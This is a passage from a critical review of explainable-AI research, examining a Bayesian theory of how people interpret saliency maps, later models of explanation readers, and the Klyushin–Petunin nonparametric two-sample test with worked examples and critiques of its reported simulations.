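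To make these exclusions, Yang and colleagues dropped people whose drawings were far from the group's average, recomputed the average, and repeated the process. They reasoned from the pilot study, where people who paid attention had tended to mark the same regions. The high loss in the true-label group fits that reasoning, since attentive people outlining a named object should mostly agree. But the rule may also leave drawings that are more uniform than people's real views. Yang and colleagues had preregistered a stricter cutoff, which would have excluded 82% and 65% of the two groups, and relaxed it after collecting the data. The main results were nearly the same under both cutoffs.

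More seriously, the two drawing groups answered different questions. The instruction for true labels was to enclose the named object, while the instruction for foils was to enclose the regions "you believe the robot attended to" when it found the named category in the picture. One drawing therefore shows where an object is and the other shows a guess about a machine's reasons, but the theory compares the saliency map with both as if they were the same kind of thing.

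The drawings and the predictions also came from different people, so the experiments test whether one group's answers follow from another group's average drawing. That is still informative, but it does not show that each person compares the map with their own explanation.

### What the maps changed

Without a map, people chose the true label in 73% of trials, although ResNet-50 classified only 34% of the photographs correctly. They therefore predicted its correct answers well but its mistakes poorly. The table gives average user fidelity, calculated from Yang and colleagues' reported coefficients.

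| Classifier's answer | Photograph only | With saliency map | Theory's prediction with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Right | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The theory reproduces the pattern well, even though its calculation doesn't include which answers were wrong. The maps helped mainly with those answers, where people still did slightly worse than a coin toss.

Whether that is an overall improvement depends on how often the classifier errs. The maps raise user fidelity by 14 points when the classifier is wrong and lower it by 3 when it is right, so they would lower average fidelity for any classifier with an accuracy above about 82%. That threshold is uncertain because the 3-point loss is imprecisely estimated. The larger 2021 experiment found a clearer loss. Maps and examples together raised user fidelity from 32.5% to 44.0% when the classifier was wrong and lowered it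 from 85.3% to 78.9% when it was right, which gives a threshold of about 64%. Both experiments deliberately used about twice as many errors as correct answers. If the effects stayed the same in ordinary use, where a good classifier is mostly right, the same explanations would make people's predictions worse on average.

In the 2022 experiment, user fidelity rose by 8 percentage points on average but fell on 33 of the 89 images. Yang and colleagues attribute the falls to poor explanations. Some must be due to chance, because with 41 people in one group and 46 in the other, the groups' user fidelity on an image would typically differ by about nine points even if the maps had no effect. Still, the theory's ability to capture declines as well as gains is a strength, because a theory in which every explanation helps would miss them.

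### How much the prior explains

Across images, the theory's predictions of user fidelity have a rank correlation of 0.86 with the fidelity people achieved, where 1 would mean that both put the images in the same order. But the theory starts from the measured answers of people who saw the same photographs without a map, and those answers alone would predict a good deal.

The published results allow a rough estimate of how much of the theory's accuracy comes from the prior. The change in user fidelity from one group to the other had a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.17, so predicting no change would give a mean squared error of 0.08² + 0.17², or about 0.035. Yang and colleagues report that the full theory's error was lower by 0.014, which leaves about 0.021. Assuming similar scatter in each condition, the averages and scatter in their regression also imply that the prior alone would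 correlate with people's answers at about 0.8. This is an ordinary correlation, so it isn't strictly comparable with the rank correlation of 0.86, but most of the 0.86 evidently comes from the prior.

The correlation is high partly because user fidelity tends to be high when the classifier is right and low when it is wrong. Any prediction that people will usually choose the true label reproduces this split, and so correlates highly with user fidelity. Squared error is a better guide because reproducing the split doesn't improve it in the same way.

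By that measure, the saliency maps do improve the prediction, since the likelihood removes about 40% of the error left by the prior. Chance differences between the two groups, which no theory could predict, probably account for about 0.008 of the original 0.035. The likelihood therefore explains about half of the predictable change. This is a respectable result for one fitted number, though much less impressive than the figure of 0.86 suggests.

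Yang and colleagues guarded against overfitting by leaving out one image at a time, fitting λ to the other 88 and predicting the missing one. The difference between the full theory and the prior alone was unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.006), but its 95% interval was wide (0.004 to 0.024), so the true contribution of the maps could be much smaller or larger than the estimate.

### Cosine against pixel distance

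To test whether the psychological parts of the theory matter, Yang and colleagues replaced them one at a time. They first replaced the cosine with the L1 (city-block) distance, taken pixel by pixel between the two maps, and the error rose by 0.005 (*p* = 0.02). They take this as evidence that people compare explanations by their features, since pixels are too small to be meaningful features for a person.

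This interpretation is difficult to accept because the cosine in the theory is also a sum over pixels. It multiplies the values of matching pixels and adds the products. Neither measure includes features such as "the feather" or "the handle", or the distance between two marked regions. A map that marks an area just outside the drawn region and one that marks the opposite edge of the picture both get a cosine of zero.

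Ignoring scale doesn't explain why the cosine does better than the L1 distance, either. Doubling every value in a map leaves its cosine with another map unchanged, which is sensible when a map's brightness is arbitrary. But Yang and colleagues also removed overall scale from the L1 distance, by rescaling each map to add up to one before computing it. For the cosine, they used a different rescaling that sets the lowest pixel to zero and the highest to one.

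Of the two rescalings, only the one that makes a map add up to one keeps the map's background. Suppose a

 saliency map of four pixels has values of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and people mark only the first pixel for "quill" and only the second for "toaster". Setting the lowest value to zero and the highest to one turns the map into 1, 0, 0, 0, so the cosines are 1 for "quill" and 0 for "toaster". Making the map add up to one gives L1 distances of 1.33 and 1.56, on a scale that runs to 2. The fitted λ can stretch such small differences, but only by the same factor for every image, while the share of background varies from map to map.

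The comparison changes both the formula and the treatment of the background, so the advantage of 0.005 could come from either. Running both formulas with both rescalings would separate their effects. Until somebody does that, the result supports the cosine as a practical choice but provides little evidence about psychology.

Cosine similarity can also favour a label because its drawing is larger. If a map marks nearly every pixel as fully important, its similarity to any solid drawing equals the square root of the share of the picture that the drawing covers. If people's drawing for "quill" covers 64% of the picture and their drawing for "toaster" covers 16%, the similarities are 0.8 and 0.4, as in the worked example. A map that gives no information would therefore favour "quill" by a factor of 7.4. A proper likelihood would correct for this, because the probabilities of all possible maps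 must add up to one for each label, but the theory's formula is scaled over distances instead. The bias matters more here because the two drawing groups had different instructions, which may have produced regions of systematically different sizes.

### What the Beta comparison tests

In the other replacement, Yang and colleagues swapped the exponential curve for a Beta distribution with two equal parameters, and the error rose by 0.015 (*p* = 0.003). This distribution is symmetric around a similarity of 0.5, so a map that barely resembles someone's own (0.2) gets the same likelihood as one that closely resembles it (0.8).

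Nobody would expect people to read explanations that way. When the parameters equal one, the Beta distribution is flat and the theory reduces to the prior alone, whose error was 0.014 higher than the full theory's. The Beta version was therefore no better than ignoring the maps. Its failure confirms that more similar maps are better evidence for a label, but the comparison with the prior had already largely shown this.

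The test does not check the exponential form itself. A straight line or a Gaussian also falls steadily with distance and might have fit as well. Even with the more than 600,000 judgements that Marjieh and colleagues used, a quadratic fit almost as well as the exponential, so 89 images were unlikely to distinguish such curves. The theory's formula comes from Shepard, but the data support only the weaker claim that people's belief in a label increases with the similarity between the shown map and the drawn one.

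### Whether people project their beliefs

The 73% figure fits the idea that people expect a classifier to see what they see, but it could also arise because people believe modern classifiers are accurate. Someone who believes this and sees a toaster will predict "toaster" without attributing any of their own thinking to the machine.

In the 2021 study, Yang and colleagues compared participants' predictions with those of an imaginary person who always recognizes the object and always assumes that the classifier does too. That person would predict all of the classifier's correct answers and none of its errors, for a user fidelity of 33% on the study's mix of pictures. The 76 participants who saw no explanations predicted 85% of the correct answers and 33% of the errors, which is closer to this pattern than to random guessing.

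Seven raters had also judged how easily they could tell each pair of categories apart. When a pair was more familiar by this measure, people did better at predicting the classifier's correct answers and worse at predicting its errors, as one would expect if they relied on their own judgement. Saliency maps weakened both effects. Well-chosen example photographs improved predictions when the classifier was right, especially for unfamiliar categories, but not when it was wrong.

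These findings show that people use their own answer as a guide to the classifier's, but not why they do so. Someone who trusts the classifier's accuracy would also be most confident about familiar categories, because they know the correct answer for those.

Questions without a correct answer are more informative. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted the choices that GPT-4o, a language model, makes when told to act on behalf of a human user. The problems included one about discounting future rewards, where there is no ground truth for the model to get right. The measure of projection compares the average prediction *P* with the model's average choice *Y* and the average human choice *X*:

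*r* = 1 − |*P* − *Y*| / ( |*P* − *Y*| + |*P* − *X*| ).

If people choose 50 on average, the model chooses 80 and the average prediction is 60, then *r* is 1 − 20/30, or 0.33. *r* is 1 when predictions match the model's choices and 0 when they match people's choices. On average, participants overestimated how similar the model's choices were to human ones. This result became stronger without the 11% of participants who showed signs of copying text, some of whom may have asked a language model for the answers.

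This is better evidence for projection than the image experiments offer, although it concerns a different kind of system. It isn't decisive, because people might expect a program that acts for a human user to choose as a human would. The comparison also uses the average human choice, so it doesn't establish that each person projected their own choice.

The reason behind the prior doesn't affect the 2022 theory's accuracy as long as someone measures the prior, but it would matter for predicting the prior for a new system. If people project their own answers onto the system, the prior should follow those answers whatever the system's reputation. If they instead trust the system to be accurate, telling them that it often fails should change the prior a lot.

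### The cost of the drawings

Yang and colleagues hope that a general theory will reduce the need to test every new explanation method on people. At present, predicting the outcome of one experiment on a new set of photographs requires two others, one with a control group to supply the prior and one to collect drawings for every label that people might consider. Collecting the drawings was manageable with two labels per photograph, but ResNet-50 chooses among 1,000. With more labels, the task would quickly become impractical without a way to generate the drawings automatically, which Yang and colleagues name as a goal.

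The theory would save effort when comparing many explanation methods on the same photographs, since the prior and the drawings don't depend on the method. But the experiments used only one method, whose smooth random masks produce soft, blurry regions. Other methods highlight scattered pixels or sharp edges, and the cosine similarity between such a map and a solid drawn region might be low even when a person would see at once that they mark the same object. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin et al., 2022) tested several attribution methods with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios and found that the usefulness of each method varied widely between scenarios. The theory might explain this variation if a method's maps are closer to people's own in some scenarios than in others. There appears to be no published test of this, and no direct replication of the original experiments.

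How a map is displayed may also matter. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) distinguishes the content of an explanation from the designer's visual encoding and from how a person perceives the result. The cosine uses only the content. This may be harmless in some cases, since Yang and colleagues (2021) found no significant difference between a coloured overlay and a version that blurred the unimportant pixels.

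It is less clear that people understand which question a map answers. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) separates pointwise maps, which show what supports one class, from contrastive maps, which show what supports one class over another, and warns that users may misinterpret them. In the 2022 experiment, people had to choose between two labels, which encourages them to read a map as contrastive, but the drawings recorded what they would expect from a pointwise map. For two breeds of terrier, someone might draw the whole dog to justify either breed, but expect a contrastive map to highlight only the ears.

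### Using the theory to choose explanations

Yang and colleagues suggest that their theory could indicate which explanations are likely to succeed, so that researchers can test those first. This needs care, because the theory defines success as user fidelity. The formula scores maps highest when they resemble people's drawing for the classifier's answer and differ from their drawing for the alternative. A researcher could meet that standard while ignoring the classifier's reasoning, by displaying people's average drawing for whichever label the classifier chose. Viewers would guess the label easily, since the map has a similarity of 1 to the right drawing, but they would learn nothing about which pixels the classifier used.

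Similarity to a person's own explanation is therefore a poor measure of quality on its own. It is more useful after other tests have established that the candidate maps are faithful. A researcher could then use the theory to pick the faithful map that people are least likely to misread.

User fidelity has limits as a goal even when the maps are faithful. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a preregistered study, the main outcome is also how often people predict an AI's decision from an explanation, over 20 test trials. The study calls this ability a minimal requirement and notes that success in such tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to how well people and AI systems perform together. For example, someone could predict that a classifier will output "cancer" without knowing whether to believe it.

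### Models of readers with memory and limited patience

Two more recent models treat reading an explanation as a choice among several strategies. Both concern tables of features, not images. For *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's decisions, for example about the quality of a wine. Each student did two sessions and saw a different display in each. There were three displays: the features alone, the features with their importance, and the features with signed attributions, which also showed which of the two answers each feature supported. The features alone were shown only in first sessions.

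The model they built from these interviews also uses an exponential, but applies it to remembered cases. The weight of an earlier case *x′* in judging a new case *x* is

*S*(*x*, *x′*) = exp(−α*d*(*x*, *x′*)) / √*t*,

where *d* is the distance between the two cases, α sets how quickly similarity falls, and *t* is the time since the person saw the earlier case. With equal distances, a case from four steps ago counts half as much as one from the previous step. The predicted probability of an answer is its share of the total weight. In the terms used earlier, this is similarity between two inputs, while Yang, Folke and Shafto use similarity between an explanation and a person's own.

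The strategies differ in what people compare. Some participants recalled cases that resembled the current one in the features marked as important for it. Others settled on a few features and ignored the explanation, or looked for patterns in the importance scores without looking at the feature values. With signed attributions, everybody used the simpler strategy of roughly adding up the bars on each side and choosing the side with the larger total.

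Bin Rawshan and colleagues then fitted the strategies to the answers of 335 people recruited online. When people saw signed attributions, the adding-up strategy again fitted best for everyone except those whose answers looked random. When they saw unsigned importance scores, 37% to 39% of sessions fitted a version of this strategy in which people supply the direction of each feature from memory, and 22% to 35% fitted the strategy that ignores the explanation.

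Adding up signed bars requires hardly any memory and no comparison with an explanation of one's own. If people do this whenever an explanation shows direction, the 2022 theory of Yang, Folke and Shafto may apply only to explanations that don't show direction. Their saliency maps didn't, since every pixel had a value between 0 and 1. People may compare such a map with their own expectations because it gives them no more direct way to work out the answer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues likewise suggest that removing negative values from saliency maps could make them harder to interpret.

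The evidence for their model is mixed. It assigned higher probability to people's actual answers than three standard machine-learning models did, but it has more parameters, and each fit used only 18 answers. On a score that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better, it did slightly better than the other models when people had no explanation or only importance scores. With signed attributions it scored 25.7, worse than a small neural network at 21.3 and a nearest-neighbour model at 22.3. The simulated users' average accuracy correlated with real users' at 0.99, but this is weak support because the simulations used parameters fitted to the same people.

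The companion model adds effort. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, studied people who used either a small decision tree or a list of weights to predict an AI's answers. Their simulated user picks the strategy with the highest value of

*V* = *U* − γ*T*,

where *U* is the probability that the strategy succeeds, *T* is the time it takes, and γ is the cost of time to that person. Someone in a hurry has a high γ and may choose a fast strategy that often fails. In the 2022 theory, the only way to represent such a person is to give them a smaller λ, as though they saw the map but found it less convincing.

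In an experiment with 340 people, the simulated users' accuracy correlated with the participants' accuracy at 0.91 across 12 conditions. The correlation fell to 0.72 in a harder task, where people had to change one feature to change the AI's answer. In that task, the model attributed about 43% of the trials with decision trees to the least accurate strategy, a quick guess based on whichever feature came to mind.

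The same experiment shows why an explanation's form can matter as much as its content. For mushrooms, people who could see the decision tree predicted 78.7% of the AI's answers, while people who could see the weights predicted 65.6%. When they had to work from memory, accuracy with the tree dropped to 63.9%, but accuracy with the weights hardly changed. A measure that compares an explanation with a person's own at a single moment would not capture this difference. Nobody seems to have fitted these models and the 2022 theory to the same data, so it is unclear whether people looking at a saliency map compare it with their own explanation, recall similar pictures, or barely use it.

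## Testing whether two objects come from the same distribution

The comparisons so far have been between single items, such as two pictures, or a saliency map and a drawing. *A Non-Parametric Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Its Application in Medicine* (Klyushin and Maistrenko, 2023) compares samples instead, representing each patient by a scrape of about 50 cells.

Replacing the cells with their average can hide what a doctor is looking for. Suppose a disease doubles the nuclear area of 5 cells in 50 and doesn't affect the rest. The patient's average rises by 10%, the same as for a healthy person whose nuclei are all 10% larger than usual.

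Instead of averaging the values to get a vector, one can sort them and record the smallest, the median, the largest and any number of quantiles in between, which keeps nearly all the information about the distribution. Klyushin and Maistrenko do this themselves when they prepare the same samples for a neural network. The better argument for a statistical approach is that two scrapes from the same person would also differ, so a measure of similarity has to allow for chance.

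### The two postulates

Klyushin replaces the assumptions of ordinary machine learning with two statistical postulates:

1. An object can be represented by a sample of values of its features.
2. Features of objects in the same class have the same distribution, and features of objects in different classes have different distributions.

Deciding whether two patients belong together then becomes a two-sample test, which either accepts or rejects the hypothesis that their samples are homogeneous.

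Klyushin's wording of the second postulate varies between "similar" and "the same", and his conference slides treat the two as equivalent. The difference matters because two women with breast cancer are very unlikely to have exactly the same distribution of nuclear area. They differ in age, stage of disease and how their slides were stained. With 50 cells from each woman, a test may not detect the difference in distribution. With 50,000, it would reject equality for almost every pair, and the postulate would fail just because there were more data. "Similar" avoids this problem but requires a measure of how different two distributions are and a limit on how much difference to allow within a class. A test of exact equality provides neither.

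The postulate also does not cover how features vary together. In *Statistical and Geometrical Approaches to Homogeneity Testing*, Klyushin and Golubeva compare patients one feature at a time. Two patients could match on area and on optical density separately, even though large nuclei are dark in one patient and pale in the other. Klyushin and Golubeva list a multivariate version of their test as future work.

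### Hill's assumption

Klyushin's test relies on a simple fact about ordering. Take *n* values from a continuous distribution, then one more from the same distribution. Before anyone looks at the numbers, the new value is equally likely to be the smallest of the *n* + 1, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It therefore falls into each of the *n* + 1 gaps around the old values with probability 1/(*n* + 1). Between the *i*-th and *j*-th smallest old values there are *j* − *i* gaps, so the probability of landing there is

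*p*ᵢⱼ = (*j* − *i*)/(*n* + 1).

Given four old values, a new one from the same distribution has a probability of 0.2 of falling between the second and third smallest, and 0.6 of falling between the smallest and the largest. This holds for any continuous distribution, so there is no need to assume that nuclear areas follow a bell curve.

The result is called Hill's assumption, after the statistician Bruce Hill. Klyushin and Golubeva note that it has been proved for independent draws and for exchangeable ones, whose order carries no information. But it holds only on average over all the samples one might have taken. Once the four old values are fixed, the second and third may be far apart, and the chance of a new value landing between them is then well above 0.2.

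### From counts to the p-statistic

Klyushin and Petunin (2003), in *A Nonparametric Test for the Equivalence of Populations*, used this fact to measure how close two samples are. Let *x* be the first sample, with *n* values, and *y* the second, with *m*. For each pair *i* < *j*, let *q*ᵢⱼ be the share of *y* values that lie between the *i*-th and *j*-th smallest *x* values. If the samples come from the same distribution, *q*ᵢⱼ should be near *p*ᵢⱼ.

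To decide what counts as near, one puts a confidence interval around *q*ᵢⱼ. Klyushin and Golubeva use the Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, whose limits are

( *q* + *z*²/2*m* ± *z* √( *q*(1 − *q*)/*m* + *z*²/4*m*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*m* ).

The constant *z* sets the width. It is 1.96 for the usual 95% interval, and Klyushin and Golubeva set it to 3, the "three-sigma" interval. The formula looks worse than it is, because the interval covers *p* exactly when

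|*q* − *p*| ≤ *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*m* ).

The p-statistic is the share of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs whose interval covers the expected value. It is not a p-value, although it also lies between 0 and 1. High values mean that the samples look alike.

The last step treats the p-statistic as another proportion and computes a Wilson interval for it. The test accepts the hypothesis that the samples are homogeneous if the interval's upper limit is above 0.95, and rejects it otherwise.

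To see how the steps fit together, let *x* be 1, 2, 3, 4 and *y* be 2.1, 2.3, 2.5, 2.7, 2.9. Every *y* value lies between the second and third *x* values.

| Pair (*i*, *j*) | Expected share | Observed share | Covered, 95% interval | Covered, three-sigma interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.2 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 1, 3 | 0.4 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1, 4 | 0.6 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 2, 3 | 0.2 | 1 | no | no |
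| 2, 4 | 0.4 | 1 | no | yes |
| 3, 4 | 0.2 | 0 | yes | yes |

The p-statistic is 3/6 (0.50) with 95% intervals and 5/6 (0.83) with three-sigma intervals. In the final step, the test accepts homogeneity if the upper limit exceeds 0.95. With six pairs, this requires a p-statistic above 0.78 for 95% intervals or 0.68 for three-sigma intervals. The test therefore rejects homogeneity with the 95% intervals and accepts it with the wider three-sigma intervals.

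In *Nonparametric Test for Change Point Detection in Time Series*, Klyushin and Martynenko compared eight formulas for the interval on samples of 100 and 300 values and concluded that the choice makes no difference. They may be right about the formula, but the interval's width matters when samples are small.

### The same data under the classical tests

The older tests summarize the two samples more simply. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of each sample at or below each point and takes the largest difference. In the example this is 0.5, since half of *x* lies below every *y*. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, also called the Mann–Whitney test, counts how often a *y* value exceeds an *x* value. In the example this happens in 10 of the 20 comparisons, the number expected if neither sample were shifted relative to the other.

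Kuiper's test is less well known but is the most similar to the p-statistic. It takes the largest difference, over all intervals, between the share of *x* values and the share of *y* values inside the interval. The p-statistic also uses intervals, but it counts how many of them show a large discrepancy.

Samples of four and five values can interleave in only 126 orders, all equally likely if the samples come from the same distribution. An exact p-value is the fraction of these orders in which the samples differ at least as much as they do in the observed order. The next table gives it for the example and for a second case in which the *y* values are 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15, far from every *x*. The last column uses the p-statistic with 95% intervals and treats low values as extreme.

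| *y* values | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Rank-sum | Kuiper | p-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All between 2 and 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.008 |
| All above 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

In the upper row, the samples have the same centre but very different spreads. The p-statistic detects this difference, while the two most popular tests do not. No other order of the nine values gives a p-statistic as low as 3/6.

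The samples in the lower row clearly don't overlap at all, yet the p-statistic is 5/6. With three-sigma intervals it is 1, the highest possible score. This is because an observed share of zero is only surprising when the expected share is large, and with four *x* values no expected share exceeds 0.6.

### Why small samples rarely lead to rejection

This weakness fades slowly as samples grow. When each sample has ten values and the test uses three-sigma intervals, the interval for a pair with an expected share of 5/11 misses that share only if all ten *y* values fall between the pair. It still covers the share if none do. The test rejects only when the intervals for at least 7 of the 45 pairs miss their expected shares, so the samples have to differ drastically for it to reject.

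When each sample has 40 values, an interval with an expected share of about one half fails if the observed share is outside roughly 25% to 72%. The 40 values form 780 pairs, and the test rejects if the p-statistic is below about 0.93. Two samples of 40 that don't overlap give a p-statistic of 0.32 with an upper limit of 0.375. Klyushin and Golubeva report the same upper limit for samples from N(0, 1) and N(4, 1), where N(*a*, *b*) is the normal distribution with mean *a* and standard deviation *b*.

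That figure of 0.32 also shows that the p-statistic is not the probability that the samples are homogeneous, though Klyushin and Martynenko call it that. If 40 values all lie below 40 others, the chance of such an arrangement under a common distribution is less than one in 10²², and nobody would say that the samples have a 32% chance of being homogeneous. Calculating a probability of homogeneity would require a prior, as in Bayes' rule, and the p-statistic doesn't use one.

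With samples of four and five values and three-sigma intervals, the p-statistic can't fall below 5/6 whatever the data are, so the test always accepts. Acceptance in such small samples is therefore no evidence that the two objects come from the same distribution, and it wouldn't justify a doctor in telling a patient that their cells match those of known cancer cases.

### The order of the samples

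The procedure above builds intervals from *x* and counts the values of *y* that fall inside them. Swapping *x* and *y* changes the result. In the first example, if the intervals are built from the five values between 2 and 3, no interval contains any of the other four values. The p-statistic is then 7/10 with 95% intervals and 10/10 with three-sigma intervals, compared with 3/6 and 5/6 before.

The p-statistic's asymmetry results only from how it is calculated, whereas the different answers Tversky's participants gave in the two orders reflected how they saw the countries. Klyushin and Martynenko remove the asymmetry by computing the p-statistic in both directions and averaging, which gives 0.6 with 95% intervals. The descriptions by Klyushin and Golubeva, and by Klyushin in 2023, use only one direction, so anyone repeating their results has to know which sample came first.

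The decision rule varies too. Klyushin and Martynenko accept homogeneity when the final interval covers 0.95, while Klyushin and Golubeva accept it when the interval's upper limit is above 0.95. The two rules disagree when the whole interval lies above 0.95. For example, if all 780 pairs pass, the p-statistic is 1 and its three-sigma interval runs from 0.989 to 1. Taken literally, Klyushin and Martynenko's rule would then reject homogeneity even if the samples were identical. The rule based on the upper limit avoids this, and is presumably what everybody means.

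### What the final interval assumes

The Wilson interval assumes independent trials with a fixed probability of success, such as coin tosses. The p-statistic violates this assumption in two ways.

The less serious case concerns the individual intervals. All the *y* values face the same two *x* values. If those happen to be far apart, every *y* value has a better chance of landing between them, so the counts vary more than coin tosses would. Under homogeneity the variance of *q*ᵢⱼ is

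*p*(1 − *p*)/*m* × (*n* + *m* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The Wilson interval omits the second factor. For two samples of 40, this factor is 81/42, or 1.93, so the true standard deviation is about 1.4 times the value used in the interval. A nominal 95% interval then covers the expected value only about 84% of the time, while a three-sigma interval covers it about 97% of the time. Three-sigma intervals are therefore a sensible choice, and their coverage is consistent with Klyushin and Golubeva's statement that each one misses in at most 5% of cases.

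The dependence between pairs is harder to repair. The interval from the 10th to the 30th value and the interval from the 10th to the 31st contain nearly the same cells, so if one fails, the other usually fails too. In the small example, three pairs fail with 95% intervals, all because the *y* values lie between 2 and 3. The final interval still counts them as three independent failures in six trials.

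With 40 values in each sample, the final step treats 780 overlapping pairs as independent and allows the p-statistic to fall only 0.023 below 0.95. If the pairs carried only as much evidence as 40 independent trials, the allowance should be about 0.10. The mismatch gets worse with more data. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so the final interval shrinks almost to a point, while the p-statistic of two homogeneous samples keeps varying from one pair of samples to the next, however large they are.

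Klyushin and Golubeva model the dependent trials with a "generalized Bernoulli scheme". They use it to guarantee an error rate below 5% for each interval when samples are large, but this guarantee doesn't cover a decision based on all the intervals together.

Klyushin and Martynenko's experiments suggest how redundant the pairs are. To find where a series of measurements changes its distribution, they compared the first 40 values with a window of 40 that slid forward one value at a time. The full test first detected a change from N(0, 1) to N(3, 1) when 12 new values had entered the window, and a change to N(0, 2) when 27 had. They also tried a shortcut that uses only the intervals starting at the smallest value, about 40 of them. It detected the change earlier than the full test in 13 of 21 cases and later in 7. The comparison is rough, since they averaged only ten runs and didn't report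 how often each version raises a false alarm. Klyushin and Martynenko prefer the full test because they consider it more robust, but dropping 95% of the intervals seems to weaken the test surprisingly little.

A simple way around the problem is to drop the final interval and instead pool the two samples, shuffle them into two new groups many times, and measure how often the shuffled p-statistic is as low as the real one. This method produced the exact p-values for the small example, and it gives the right false-positive rate whatever the dependence between pairs.

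### The 2023 simulations

Klyushin's main evidence for the test is a simulation in the 2023 paper. He generated 100 pairs of samples at each of five sizes and recorded how often each test rejected the hypothesis that both samples came from the same distribution. Sensitivity is the rejection rate among pairs whose distributions differ. The distributions are N(0, 1) and N(0.5, 1) in the columns for a shift in mean, and N(0, 1) and N(0, 2) in the columns for a change in spread.

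| Size of each sample | Shift in mean: Klyushin–Petunin | Shift in mean: Wilcoxon | Change in spread: Klyushin–Petunin | Change in spread: Wilcoxon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

With samples of 10, the Klyushin–Petunin test detects almost no differences, as expected from the arithmetic above. With samples of 20 or more, it does better than Wilcoxon's test in every row. Klyushin concludes that it works better "in all the hypothetical situations", but the top row is a counterexample. He also advises using samples of more than 40 and says that this is easy to arrange, but scrapes average about 50 cells, so some patients may well have too few.

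The comparison for spread is little evidence of how good the Klyushin–Petunin test is, because Wilcoxon's test is designed to detect a shift, not a change in spread. The traditional choice for normal data is an F-test, which compares the two variances. It would detect this change about half the time with samples of 10 and about 99% of the time with samples of 40, compared with 3% and 80% for the Klyushin–Petunin test. The F-test depends on the data being normal, and some loss of power is acceptable in a test that works with any continuous distribution, but the loss with samples of 10 is very large.

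Klyushin says the comparison is with the signed-rank test, which is meant for paired data, such as the same patient's measurements before and after treatment. His samples are independent, so he should have used the rank-sum test. The name may be a slip, and the two tests have similar sensitivity anyway for normal data with a shift in mean. It is stranger that the Wilcoxon test has rejection rates of 12% to 20% in 100 trials when only the spread changes. It should reject only 5% or 6% of the time, and the difference is too large to be chance.

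The specificity figures are also not comparable, because Klyushin defines specificity differently for the two tests. Specificity is the share of homogeneous pairs that a test correctly accepts, and he uses this definition for his own test, which scores between 0.90 and 0.98. For Wilcoxon's test, he defines it as the frequency of p-values below 0.05 when the distributions are identical. That is the false-positive rate, for which low values are good. The table gives it as 0.00 at four of the sizes and 0.31 at size 30. A reader who compared the columns directly would think that Wilcoxon's test nearly always finds differences that don't exist, but the zeros mean that it found none at those four sizes.

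The corrected figures don't make sense either. A test at the 5% level should produce about five false positives in 100 trials, so four results of zero and one of 31 are both very unlikely. The number of trials is also unclear. The text gives 30 pairs for this part of the experiment, but 30 pairs can't produce a score of 0.98, because 29 out of 30 is 0.97.

The most serious difficulty is that the best-known figure, the sensitivity of 0.94 at size 40, is higher than any test could achieve with the simulation's false-positive rate of 10%. Consider a test designed only to distinguish the case where both samples come from N(0.25, 1) from the case where one comes from N(0, 1) and the other from N(0.5, 1). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best possible test between two fully specified hypotheses, even this test would detect the difference at most 72% of the time with a false-positive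 rate of 5%, and at most 83% of the time with a rate of 10%. It would need a false-positive rate of at least 25% to reach 94%. The Klyushin–Petunin test cannot do better, since it does not use any advance information about the distributions.

Each figure comes from about 100 trials, so chance could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. The Wilcoxon sensitivity of 0.62 is close to what theory predicts for this shift, so the samples were probably as described. Either the true sensitivity is well below 0.94, or the test rejects homogeneous samples much more often than Klyushin found. The second would not be surprising, given the dependence between pairs. Repeating the simulation with 10,000 pairs could settle the question.

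### Against Kolmogorov–Smirnov

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a fairer comparison for the p-statistic than the Wilcoxon test, because it responds to any difference between two distributions, not just a shift. According to Klyushin's slides, when samples overlap heavily, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test "fails" in almost half the cases, the Wilcoxon test in all of them, and the p-statistic in a third.

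Klyushin and Golubeva tabulate results for samples of 40. They compared five normal distributions with means from 0 to 4, and then five with mean 0 and standard deviations from 1 to 5. Each set gives ten pairs of distributions. All three tests distinguished all ten pairs when the means differed, but even the smallest difference was a full standard deviation, which is fairly easy to detect.

When the spreads differed, Wilcoxon's test missed the difference in all ten pairs, Kolmogorov–Smirnov in four and the p-statistic in three. Both Kolmogorov–Smirnov and the p-statistic missed the three pairs among N(0, 3), N(0, 4) and N(0, 5). The p-statistic therefore did better than Kolmogorov–Smirnov on only one pair, N(0, 2) and N(0, 5), for which Kolmogorov–Smirnov gave a p-value of 0.097.

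The result for that pair looks like chance. Kolmogorov–Smirnov did distinguish N(0, 2) from N(0, 4), with a p-value of 0.014, and the larger difference should be easier to detect. Klyushin's slides describe 100 samples per case, with averaged p-statistics and p-values, but an average p-value doesn't show how often a test rejects. The tables also can't show how often the tests wrongly reject. Every comparison of a distribution with itself has a p-value of exactly 1.000, which suggests that Klyushin and Golubeva compared each sample with itself and not with a fresh one.

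Klyushin and Golubeva also tested rounded data, since people round real measurements. Rounding the same samples to two decimal places created about four repeated values in each. Hill's assumption rules out such ties, so they adjusted the expected shares to allow for them. The test then missed the same three pairs as before. However, the upper limit for N(0, 1) and N(0, 2) fell from 0.741 to 0.412, a big change for a small alteration to the data. This didn't affect the decision, but it would matter to anyone who uses the p-statistic as a degree of similarity.

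### The missing benchmark

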